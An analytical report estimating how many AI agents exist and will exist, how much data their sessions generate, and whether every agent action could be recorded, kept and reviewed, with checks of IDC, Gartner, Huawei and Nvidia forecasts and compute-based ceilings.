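# How many AI agents there will be, how much data they will produce, and whether every action can be logged, kept and reviewed

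## What is being counted: agents, actions and records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools (such as a web search or a command on a computer), seeing the results and deciding what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and deal with customers, and this use is growing quickly. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the amount of text agents consumed grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026, reaching nearly five times the amount consumed by people using the models directly.

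Forecasts of the number of agents range from about one billion by 2029 to 900 billion by 2035. If agents do come to outnumber people, a practical question is whether people can record everything the agents do, keep the records and check them. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts. "A billion agents" could mean a billion programs that somebody set up and mostly leaves idle, or a billion all working at this moment. "Everything they do" could mean one line per action, or every word the model processed before each action.

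### One short session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, handles a small job. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The Codex program on the user's computer then assembles a prompt containing standing instructions for the model, a list of the tools it may call, a note on which folders it may change, the folder it is working in and, at the end, the user's request.

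The program sends this prompt to the model. Software on the model's side converts the text into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes (about four bytes of English each), and the model produces new tokens in reply. In Bolin's example, the reply contains some reasoning and a tool call to run `cat README.md`, the command that prints the file. The model cannot run commands itself, so the Codex program runs this one, adds the call and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back. The model may reply with another tool call, and this can go on for hundreds of rounds. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call, only a message that the diagram is done. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the program adds the complaint to the same prompt and the loop starts again.

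A *session* is everything from the first instruction to the last step. An *action* is any step by which the agent affects something outside the model. This is nearly always a tool call, and the simplest rule is to count every call, even a harmless one like printing a file. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the whole session, including its messages, model outputs, tool calls and results.

Sessions vary widely in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code, a similar product from Anthropic, in their daily work. The median session had 25 tool calls, but the mean was 101, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. Estimates of total actions should use the mean, because multiplying the number of sessions by the median would here give only about a quarter of the total.

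Actions also vary in how much they matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and researchers use both "turn" and "request" for the stretch between a user's message and the agent's final answer. A session can contain several turns. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers four of Microsoft's workplace AI services and reports an average of 2.6 turns per session in Deep Research, which handles long research tasks. Agents can also start other agents. Zheng and Yang treat such a job as a tree of sessions, with a branch for each helper agent, so one user request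 may add several sessions to the count.

### Event records, full traces and their size

The size of a record depends on how much of the trajectory it keeps. An *event record* is a short structured entry showing which agent did what, when, under whose authority and with what result. For the README job, it might hold the names of the agent and the user, the time, the command `cat README.md` and the fact that the command succeeded. A *full trace* also keeps all the text the model read and wrote, including the file's contents and the standing instructions.

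The longer record is useful because a list of actions often cannot explain a failure. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find four kinds of information in every step of a trajectory: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the action it took and what the environment returned. They describe an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step but shows no visible sign of trouble until it enters an endless loop. Event records would reveal the loop but probably not the misunderstanding that caused it. Even a detailed log may leave the most useful part unreadable. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session by default, but the text of the reasoning is encrypted.

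Full traces are also very repetitive, because the program sends the conversation back to the model at every step. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a typical step involved about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. At four bytes a token, saving the complete input and output of that step would take about 480 kilobytes. Saving only the new text would take 4.4 kilobytes, about a hundredth as much. "Keep everything" can mean either, since both preserve the same information if the system can put the pieces back together. That is not always easy, because agents shorten or edit their own history as it grows. Zheng and Yang found such changes in 80% of the sessions on a service they run.

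Units of data go up by a factor of a thousand at each step. A megabyte holds roughly the plain text of one long novel.

| Unit | Bytes | As plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobyte (KB) | 1 thousand | half a page |
| Megabyte (MB) | 1 million | one long novel |
| Gigabyte (GB) | 1 billion | 1,000 novels |
| Terabyte (TB) | 1 trillion | 1 million novels |
| Petabyte (PB) | 1,000 trillion | 1 billion novels |
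| Exabyte (EB) | 1 million trillion | 1 trillion novels |
| Zettabyte (ZB) | 1 billion trillion | 1,000 trillion novels |

A zettabyte comes to about 120,000 novels for every person alive.

### Four ways to count agents

A *deployed agent* is one that somebody has set up and put to use, whether or not it is running at a given moment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployed" broadly, to include agents open to the public, those for selected customers and those an organisation uses only internally. The number of deployed agents is useful for working out how many need an identity and an owner, but it is a poor guide to how much data they will produce, since a deployed agent might run ten thousand sessions tomorrow or none.

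*Sessions per day* measures activity, and it can be far larger than the number of sessions open at once. Arya and colleagues report that Microsoft's Enterprise Chat handled 13.2 million sessions in 24 hours, with about 349,000 open at the same time. Enterprise Chat also calls tools, but in shorter loops than the company's other services.

*Concurrent agents* are the agent sessions running at the same moment. This is the count that matters for computing capacity, because every running session uses some of a chip's capacity. Research groups count concurrent agents when they estimate how many agents the world's AI chips could run, as in the October 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

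A *human-equivalent worker* is the amount of AI output, rather than a program, that somebody judges equal to one person's working day on tasks AI can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, divides the tokens that the models produce in a day by the tokens that a person gets through in a day. The second number is hard to estimate. If human thought runs at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens. Epoch AI also estimated a working day at 800,000 to 8 million tokens, based on how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used on software tasks that take a person an hour.

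The estimate depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 80 million workers by the first method and 2.4 to 24 million by the second. Its combined estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. None of these figures is a count of running agents, since one "worker" might be a single long session or a hundred short ones.

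### Converting one count into another

A theorem about queues ties sessions per day to concurrent agents. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it as

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time that each one stays. One of their examples is a maternity ward. Five mothers arrive each day and stay for 2.5 days on average, so on an average day the ward has 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 mothers in it. For agents, the law becomes: concurrent sessions = sessions started per unit of time × average duration.

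If a million agents are running at any moment and the average session lasts ten minutes, there will be 144 million sessions a day, because a day contains 144 ten-minute periods. The total depends as much on session length as on the number of agents running at once. If sessions averaged one minute, the total would be 1.44 billion a day.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. If A is the area under a graph of the number of sessions under way at each moment over a period T, the average number under way is A/T. A is also the total duration of all the sessions, since each session adds one minute to the area for every minute it lasts. With N sessions, the average duration is therefore A/N and the arrival rate is N/T. Multiplying the two gives A/T, the average number under way. Sessions need not arrive evenly or finish in order, and the result is exact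 if none is under way at the start or end of the period.

The arithmetic is reliable, but it is easy to use the wrong inputs, because the law requires the mean duration and published figures are often medians. Anthropic reports a median of about 45 seconds for a turn in Claude Code, at which rate a million concurrent agents would complete 1.9 billion turns a day. Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 4.3 minutes per request, which would give 335 million requests a day. The two groups of users differ, so the comparison is loose, but a few very long runs will nearly always pull the mean well above the median.

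Peak counts cause a similar problem. In Arya and colleagues' data, Deep Research had 691,293 sessions in eight days, with at most 11,358 open at once. The average number open cannot be higher than that peak, so by Little's law sessions stayed open for at most 3.2 hours on average. The true average could be much lower.

A count of agents also depends on whether it includes all open sessions or only those running. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses 35,037 sessions of a coding agent and finds that the median session was executing for only 20% of the time it was open. Sessions spent the rest of the time waiting for a person's approval or next instruction, sometimes overnight. If running time were also 20% of total open time across all sessions, there would be five million open sessions for every million running. Little's law holds for either count, provided the duration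 used is working time for running sessions and total open time for open ones.

### Recording, keeping and reviewing

In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average request involved 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, which is about 25 tool calls in ten minutes. At that pace, 144 million ten-minute sessions a day would contain roughly 3.6 billion actions. Recording those actions, keeping the records and reviewing them face different obstacles, so whether each is possible is a separate question.

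Recording means writing something down when the action happens. The main obstacle is that somebody has to put recording software at a point the action passes through. Volume is a lesser problem, since 3.6 billion entries a day is about 42,000 a second, spread over a great many computers. In the README job, recording is easy because the Codex program carries out every command and can log each one. It is often harder for the company that supplies the model. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but it has no reliable way to group the separate requests that arrive from agents its customers have built. A website that an agent visits can record only what the agent does there, as Chan and colleagues point out, and people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware may bypass such records.

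Keeping a record means storing it for as long as someone might need it. Storage and law both limit this. At one kilobyte each, those 3.6 billion actions would take up 3.6 terabytes a day, which fits on a single hard drive, though full traces need far more. Legal limits can apply long before storage runs out. Chan and colleagues warn that agents' logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that business customers increasingly want services that log nothing. OpenAI offers such an arrangement, and Bolin explains that this is one reason Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, so that OpenAI doesn't need to store it between steps.

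Reviewing means a person or machine reads what the agent did and judges it. The amount that can be reviewed is limited by the attention available. If people spent ten seconds on each action, reviewing one day's 3.6 billion actions would take 1.25 million eight-hour working days.

An agent's actions can be reviewed without being stored. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring of agents to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone storing the chat. But a live check catches only problems that are recognisable at that moment, whereas investigators can go back to a stored log after something has gone wrong. Stored logs are not always reviewed, and most of the session logs that Claude Code and Codex save by default probably sit unread on developers' disks.

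## Checking the published forecasts of agent numbers

The best-known forecasts of agent numbers come from two market research firms, IDC and Gartner, and two makers of computing hardware, Huawei and Nvidia. Each forecast is for some kind of deployed agent, and none of the announcements includes a calculation that an outsider could repeat. All four companies also have something to sell to people who expect many agents.

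IDC's forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 is perhaps the most widely quoted. A footnote on a slide from Microsoft (2025) gives its source as a short IDC report of May 2025 that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which lets companies keep track of their agents, and Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* cites the forecast when explaining what the product is for. IDC earns its money from research, including *Microsoft Agent 365*, a ten-page report on the product that costs $7,500.

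IDC has since published forecasts from a new model. *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) projects more than a billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The model covers agents inside business applications, standalone products, agents that employees configure with little or no code, and agents that developers build to order. A Chinese article by IDC from early 2026 makes clear that the model covers only agents that businesses use, and gives totals of 28.6 million for 2025 and 2.216 billion for 2030.

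In July, IDC presented the same figures, with 79.4 million for 2026, in a report on "daily active agents", according to Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *From Token to DAA* (2026) reports that Robin Li, founder of the Chinese AI company Baidu, had proposed that measure two months earlier. Cheng's *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric* explains that it counts agents that complete useful tasks each day. It should therefore exclude an agent that somebody set up and then forgot.

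Gartner sells research and advice to executives and technology suppliers. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner did not explain its method in the announcement, though the Greek outlet Infocom reports that it drew on several surveys and usage data. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030, again without explaining its method.

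Huawei, which sells network, computing and storage equipment, expects nine billion people and 900 billion agents to be connected by 2035 (Huawei, 2025). Its researchers held more than 200 workshops and spoke to over 100 experts, but the announcement doesn't show how they arrived at 900 billion. Nvidia sells the chips that many agents run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's March 2026 conference that Nvidia could one day have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents. Sreedharan (2026) points out in *100 AI agents per worker* that this projection comes from a company with unusual access to capital and computing power.

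The last column of the table uses today's world population of about 8.3 billion, except in Nvidia's case.

| Forecaster | Date | What it counts | Target year | Number of agents | Agents per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, with Microsoft as sponsor | May 2025 | "AI agents" | 2028 | 1.3 billion | 0.16 |
| IDC | December 2025 | Business agents active each day | 2029 | Over 1 billion | 0.12 |
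| IDC | Early 2026 | Active business agents | 2030 | 2.216 billion | 0.27 |
| Gartner | April 2026 | Agents in use at an average Global Fortune 500 firm | 2028 | Over 150,000 per firm (75 million at 500 firms) | 0.009 |
| Gartner | September 2026 | Autonomous agents of people, companies and governments | 2030 | Over 10 billion | 1.2 |
| Huawei | September 2025 | Agents connected to people | 2035 | 900 billion | 108 |
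| Huang, reported by Sreedharan | March 2026 | Agents working with Nvidia's staff | About 2036 | 7.5 million | 100 per employee |

IDC's forecast implies that there will still be nearly four people for every business agent in 2030. Dou reports in *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* that IDC forecasts over 350 million agents in China by 2031, also about one for every four people. Gartner forecasts that agents will slightly outnumber people by 2030, and Huawei forecasts that they will outnumber people a hundred to one by 2035.

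### Testing IDC's forecast from the inside

If a forecast gives several numbers, anyone can test it by dividing one by another. IDC's December article is a good candidate, because it also describes what the agents will do in 2029. They will carry out 217 billion actions a day and consume 3.7 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of over $68 billion a year. With a billion agents, that works out as follows:

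- 217 billion actions ÷ 1 billion agents = 217 actions per agent per day
- 3.7 trillion tokens ÷ 217 billion actions = 17 tokens per action
- $68 billion ÷ (3.7 trillion tokens × 365 days) = about $50 per million tokens

The first result, 217 actions a day, is believable for a busy agent. It equals about two of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, which averaged 101 tool calls each. Seventeen tokens per action, or about a dozen words, is far too few. A typical step in their data involved some 120,000 tokens, and the model's output alone was 214 tokens.

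IDC's daily total also looks too small. China used an average of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to National Data Bureau figures reported by Global Times. That is 38 times what IDC expects all the world's business agents to use per day in 2029. Some of the Chinese tokens went to chatbots and other uses, but if agents used even 3% of them, China alone would exceed IDC's total.

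The price, however, looks too high. At $50 per million tokens, a year of usage at China's March rate would cost about $2.6 trillion. IDC itself estimates that businesses worldwide will spend $940 billion on AI in 2026, according to BizTechReports' *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026).

The unit may be the explanation. IDC's article writes it as "TeraTokens/Calls", which might mean calls to a model. Seventeen calls per action would make sense if an "action" is a whole task, since the average request in Zhu and colleagues' data involved 10.8 tool calls. The price would then be $50 per million calls, or 5 cents per million tokens if each call used a thousand tokens.

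Other evidence suggests that IDC did mean tokens. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), a set of IDC slides, labels the same 3.7 trillion "Tokens/day", though its footnotes define a TeraToken as a trillion "tokens/calls". English-language reports from China also use "token calls" where the writers plainly mean tokens. IDC expects China to consume 40 quadrillion tokens in 2026, according to *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (CnTechPost, 2026), and BizTechReports gives the same forecast as 40,000 trillion "Token calls". That is about 110 trillion a day. If the units match, IDC's forecast for China in 2026 is about 30 times its forecast for all the world's agents in 2029.

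The token count may also be wrong by a factor of a thousand. At 3.7 quadrillion tokens a day, each action would use 17,000 tokens and a million tokens would cost 5 cents, both reasonable figures. This is only a guess, but the footnotes on IDC's slides give the correct size for the prefix, which makes such an error less likely.

Ordinary software steps that use no model cannot explain the low average either. If the steps that do use a model were as large as a coding agent's, only about one action in 7,000 could involve a model, and it would be odd to call such a system an agent.

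IDC's later article gives yearly totals for 2025 and 2030, which can be compared with the December forecast. It uses the term "tasks" instead of "actions", but the numbers seem to belong to the same series.

| Year | Active agents | Actions or tasks per day | Per agent per day | Tokens per action or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 28.6 million | 121 million | 4 | 11 |
| 2029 | Over 1 billion | 217 billion | 217 | 17 |
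| 2030 | 2.216 billion | 1.14 trillion | 513 | 368,000 |

In IDC's forecast, the numbers of agents and actions grow fairly steadily, but tokens per action rise more than 20,000-fold between 2029 and 2030. The 2025 total of 500 billion tokens is also implausible, because it is less than 40 minutes of the output that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 alone. IDC also gives the wrong growth rate for tokens, 3,418% a year, when its starting and final figures imply about 4,900%.

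The 2030 figure of 368,000 tokens per task is more realistic, since a coding agent uses about that many in three steps. It implies a world total of 418 quadrillion tokens a day, roughly 3,000 times China's usage in March 2026. Growth on that scale is conceivable, since Chinese usage grew more than a thousandfold in two years. But at $50 per million tokens, the total would cost $7,600 trillion a year, dozens of times the output of the world economy. The price would have to fall below 0.7 cents per million tokens to keep the bill under $1 trillion a year.

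IDC's token and cost figures are unsuitable for estimating the size of agents' records. Its agent counts are more useful, as rough estimates of how many business agents will be active on a given day. They also cast doubt on the older, Microsoft-sponsored forecast of 1.3 billion agents in 2028. Growth at a constant yearly rate from 79.4 million agents in 2026 to 2.216 billion in 2030 would give about 420 million in 2028, roughly a third of that forecast. The older forecast may have included idle agents.

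The figure of 217 billion actions a day is also usable, but with a wide margin of error. If an action is one tool call, there would be 217 billion event records a day. If it is a whole task with 17 calls, there would be 3.7 trillion. The figure also depends heavily on how busy agents become. IDC forecasts that between 2025 and 2029 the number of agents will rise about 40-fold and the number of actions per agent about 50-fold, so a planner who checks only the agent count would miss the larger of the two increases.

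### Testing the other forecasts

Gartner's announcements contain fewer numbers, but one can still compare them with each other and with IDC's. If 500 firms each had 150,000 agents, they would have 75 million in total. IDC's model implies about 420 million business agents for the same year, and the largest companies could quite possibly have about a fifth of them.

Gartner's forecast starts from an oddly low figure. Fewer than 15 agents at each of 500 firms means fewer than 7,500 agents in 2025, while IDC puts the worldwide total that year at 28.6 million. Microsoft, one of the 500, reported more than 100,000 agents on its own systems, probably in late 2025, while it was still planning its move to Agent 365. Those agents alone would bring the average across the 500 firms to more than 200. Gartner may have been thinking of a typical firm rather than the mean, or it may have counted only agents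 that IT departments officially run. The predicted ten-thousandfold growth in three years depends heavily on the low starting figure, so it is better to ignore the growth rate and judge the forecast of 150,000 agents per firm separately.

The 75 million agents at large firms would make up less than 1% of the 10 billion that Gartner predicts by 2030. Growth between 2028 and 2030 could close part of the gap, but most of the 10 billion would have to belong to smaller firms, governments and private individuals. This fits the text of Gartner's prediction, which describes agents that find out which public services their users are eligible for and submit the requests. IDC's forecast of 2.2 billion for 2030 excludes personal agents, so it is compatible with Gartner's total if there are also nearly eight billion agents outside business, or almost one for every person alive.

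The word "autonomous" makes the September 2026 prediction of 10 billion agents harder to believe. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers in charge of business software and found that only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight. The prediction doesn't define "autonomous", and a looser definition would make 10 billion easier to reach.

Huawei's 900 billion agents is exactly 100 for each of nine billion people, and Huang's 7.5 million is exactly 100 for each of 75,000 employees. The ratios are so round that somebody probably chose them first and then multiplied by the number of people.

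Even so, Huawei's number would not require faster growth than other firms already forecast. IDC forecasts that the number of agents will grow about 2.4-fold a year until 2030. If that growth continued for another five years, IDC's 2.2 billion would become about 170 billion in 2035, and Gartner's 10 billion would become about 775 billion. But neither firm has published a forecast that far ahead, and growth from a very small base usually slows well before ten years have passed.

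Huawei's *Exploring the Intelligent World* also predicts a 100,000-fold increase in token use, which allows a rough check of whether its two forecasts are consistent. It does not state the base year. If the base were the 100 trillion tokens a day that China alone used at the end of 2025, each of the 900 billion agents would have 11 million tokens a day, enough for about 90 steps of the size that Zhu and colleagues recorded. On that assumption the two forecasts are compatible, but this does not show that the world will have enough chips to run so many agents. Estimates from computing capacity can help to answer that question.

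### Counts of agents that already exist

Microsoft has published some of the few actual counts of agents. By March 2026 it could see more than 500,000 running inside the company, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents*. Cyber Magazine (2026) gives Microsoft's workforce as 228,000, which works out to about 2.2 agents per employee. The count had been just over 100,000 not long before. Employees no doubt built many new agents in between, but some of the increase may be older agents that Agent 365 detected for the first time.

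Microsoft's 500,000 agents are already more than three times the average of 150,000 that Gartner forecasts for a large firm in 2028. That makes the forecast look attainable, although a company that makes software for building agents is hardly typical. Microsoft's ratio of 2.2 agents per employee is still well below Huang's 100 and the ten per salesperson that Gartner (2026) expects by 2028. Gartner also expects that fewer than 40% of salespeople will say then that agents have improved their productivity.

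The numbers outside Microsoft are larger. VentureBeat reports that tens of millions of agents appeared in Agent 365's registry of known agents within two months of the product's preview release. IDC expects 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026, so a single company's registry already held a similar number.

However, a listed agent may be inactive. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) explains that administrators use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. A count can also depend heavily on what is treated as one agent. The same article reports that Cowork, one of Microsoft's newest agents, has 58,000 active users inside the company. A registry could list Cowork once, but counting a separate agent for each user would give 58,000.

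Most of Microsoft's internal agents may be idle on any given day. CalcSnippets, a site that summarised the company's March announcement, reports that the 500,000 agents gave about 65,000 responses a day in total. If that figure is right, at least 87% of them gave no response on an average day. But the source is weak and second-hand, and some agents may work in the background without responding to anyone.

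A billion agents responding at the same rate would produce 130 million responses a day. Even if each response took ten actions, that would be 1.3 billion actions a day, less than 1% of the 217 billion in IDC's forecast. IDC leaves idle agents out of its count, which accounts for some of the difference.

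## Estimating agent numbers from computing capacity

Every running agent takes up part of a chip. Anyone who knows how much computing capacity the world has, and how much of it one agent needs, can therefore estimate how many agents could run at once:

concurrent agents = available computing capacity ÷ capacity one agent needs

An estimate based on computing capacity gives the number of agents that the hardware could support, whereas market forecasts try to predict how many agents people will want. Outsiders can check the estimate's inputs, because chip makers publish sales figures and engineers can test how many agents a machine will serve. The estimate does not limit how many agents can be deployed, since an idle agent needs no chip. The hard part is deciding how much computing capacity one agent needs, and different answers have changed the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

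### Early estimates

An early version of the calculation appeared in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog, wanted to show that AI systems could rival humanity in numbers even if each was no more capable than a person. He assumed that a developer would train the first human-level system in about 2036 using 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform). Running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer then used the same amount of computing to run the system, it would get

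10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later made a similar estimate for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, the chips were performing about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the same chips could generate three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies of the model at ten tokens a second each.

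Both estimates assume that a developer runs a model on the chips that trained it. That made sense for a single company just after a training run, but it is a poor way to estimate the world total. A company with a valuable model can rent more chips, and Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power. A world estimate should therefore start from all the chips in existence.

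Karnofsky also imagined that a developer would start copying its AI once it reached human level. In practice, companies began running agents in large numbers while the models were still much better at some tasks than at others. Engineers also no longer have to guess how much computing capacity an agent needs. They can measure it, and they have found that it varies a great deal with the model, the speed and the length of the session.

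### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of seven million human-equivalent workers at OpenAI starts from the number of tokens the company's models generate, which Epoch AI worked out in two ways.

The first estimate started from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit of AI computing power. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100s, was running models, and the rest was for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their top speed, so the total came to about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

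The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the hardware estimate covers a tenfold range and the message length is a guess.

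Dividing that total by the tokens in one person's working day gave 80 million workers when the day was estimated from the speed of human thought, but only 2.4 to 24 million when it was estimated from software tasks. The first figure treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thinking, but the ratio depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text, for example, with far fewer tokens than a person would think through. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to match a person's working day. Epoch AI was unsure which ratio to trust, so it gave weight to both methods, and seven million is the median of the combined estimate.

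Older estimates often divided available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's instead. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median.

The brain method gives such a low number because it assigns each worker so much computing. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, with which GPT-5 could write 140 to 860 million tokens. The highest METR-based estimate for a day's work is only 8 million tokens. The brain figure is very uncertain. With Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the answer would be about a million workers.

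Epoch AI's "workers" can be compared loosely to running agents. A session that writes 30 tokens a second continuously produces 2.6 million tokens in 24 hours, which is within the METR range for one working day. By that measure, one agent writing around the clock does about as much software work as one person, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would keep about 7.3 million agents writing. This figure is so close to Epoch AI's median partly by luck.

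### Why many agents can share a chip

An AI model runs most efficiently when it serves many users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). To write one token, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to move all 500 gigabytes of parameters from its memory to its processors, but it can then use them to write the next token for every user at the same time.

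Suppose that B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the time to serve them all, in milliseconds, is about

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B).

The term 1.5B is the time the processors spend on arithmetic. The other expression is the time spent moving data, which is 869 milliseconds for the parameters, however many users there are, plus half a millisecond for each user's conversation. The two kinds of work can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

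A single user of the rack would wait 870 milliseconds. With 869 users, each would wait about 1,300 milliseconds, so the rack would do 869 times as much work in about one and a half times as long. Past that point the processors are fully busy, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

Long conversations need more arithmetic and memory per user, so fewer users are enough to keep the processors fully busy. With 25,000 tokens of input per user, it takes only 130 users. Real racks also produce less than an idealized model predicts. When Epoch AI adjusted its model to match published tests, its estimate of output per rack in the 8,000-token case fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

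### Measuring agents per megawatt

In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a direct measurement of how many agents a machine can run at once, described in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The firm recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. To test a machine, it replays these sessions as if many agents were working at the same time. It doubles the number of agents until the machine becomes too slow, then searches for the exact maximum.

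In the easiest tier, service is "too slow" if fewer than three-quarters of requests receive at least 20 tokens a second, or if fewer than 95% of replies begin within ten seconds. The two harder tiers require 60 and 180 tokens a second. Dividing the maximum number of agents by the power used gives the number of agents per megawatt.

The simulated agents are busier than most real ones because they never wait for a person. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, they pause after each tool call for about as long as a real tool would take, typically one second and at most five. The power figure covers the AI chips and their attached memory, but not cooling, networking or ordinary processors.

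Nvidia published the launch results for its own chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download:

| Chip | Agents per megawatt | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H200 (older) | 2,600 | 1.4 |
| GB300 (newer) | 61,400 | 57.5 |

The gap of more than twentyfold probably exaggerates the difference in hardware. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that its setup might have room for improvement. Nvidia also gives the easiest tier as 30 tokens a second and Artificial Analysis gives it as 20, so the exact speed behind these numbers is unclear.

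Artificial Analysis has since made total tokens per second its main result, shown against the speed each agent receives. The June figures are therefore still the most convenient for counting agents, though engineers have no doubt found ways to fit in more agents since then.

### A ceiling for the whole world

The other input is the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The chips themselves account for 12 gigawatts of this, and cooling and everything else in the data centre account for the rest.

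Business Today (2026) reports almost the same figures, 29.6 and 11.8 gigawatts, from Stanford University's AI Index. Their ratio is 2.5, the same as Epoch AI assumed, so Stanford probably used Epoch AI's numbers. A Gartner forecast, reported by Tom's Hardware, is a more independent check. Gartner expects AI servers to use 31% of the 565 terawatt-hours that data centres consume in 2026, an average of 20 gigawatts. This is about right, because a server's power use includes more than its AI chips but excludes the building's cooling, so it should fall between 12 and 30 gigawatts.

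We multiplied the 12 gigawatts by the test results to make our own estimate of how many agents the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run at once.

| Assumption | Agents per megawatt | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip is as efficient as an H200 | 2,600 | 31 million |
| A rough mix of old and new chips | 18,000 | 220 million |
| Every chip is as efficient as a GB300 | 61,400 | 740 million |

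The figure of 740 million is a ceiling, and the middle row is more realistic. In its article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. At 57.5 agents each, they could run 196 million agents on about 3.2 gigawatts. If the remaining 8.8 gigawatts of chips performed no better than the H200, they would add 23 million. This estimate overstates the capacity of the GB200, the earlier of the two models, and may understate that of Google's and Amazon's chips, which were not part of the first tests.

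Epoch AI's own model of those 3.4 million chips produces a similar estimate. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, close to the average in Artificial Analysis's sessions, the chips could generate six billion tokens a second. That would serve 170 million users at once, at 35 tokens a second each.

The number of agents that could have run was lower for several reasons, one of which is that real sessions can be much longer. The typical step that Zhu and colleagues recorded involved about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, more than four times the average input in the test. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI's model gives only 500 million tokens a second, enough for 14 million users. That figure is too low for agents because the model treats every request as new, while a well-run service saves its work on the earlier text, which makes up nearly all of the input. The true figure for long sessions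 must lie between 14 million and 220 million.

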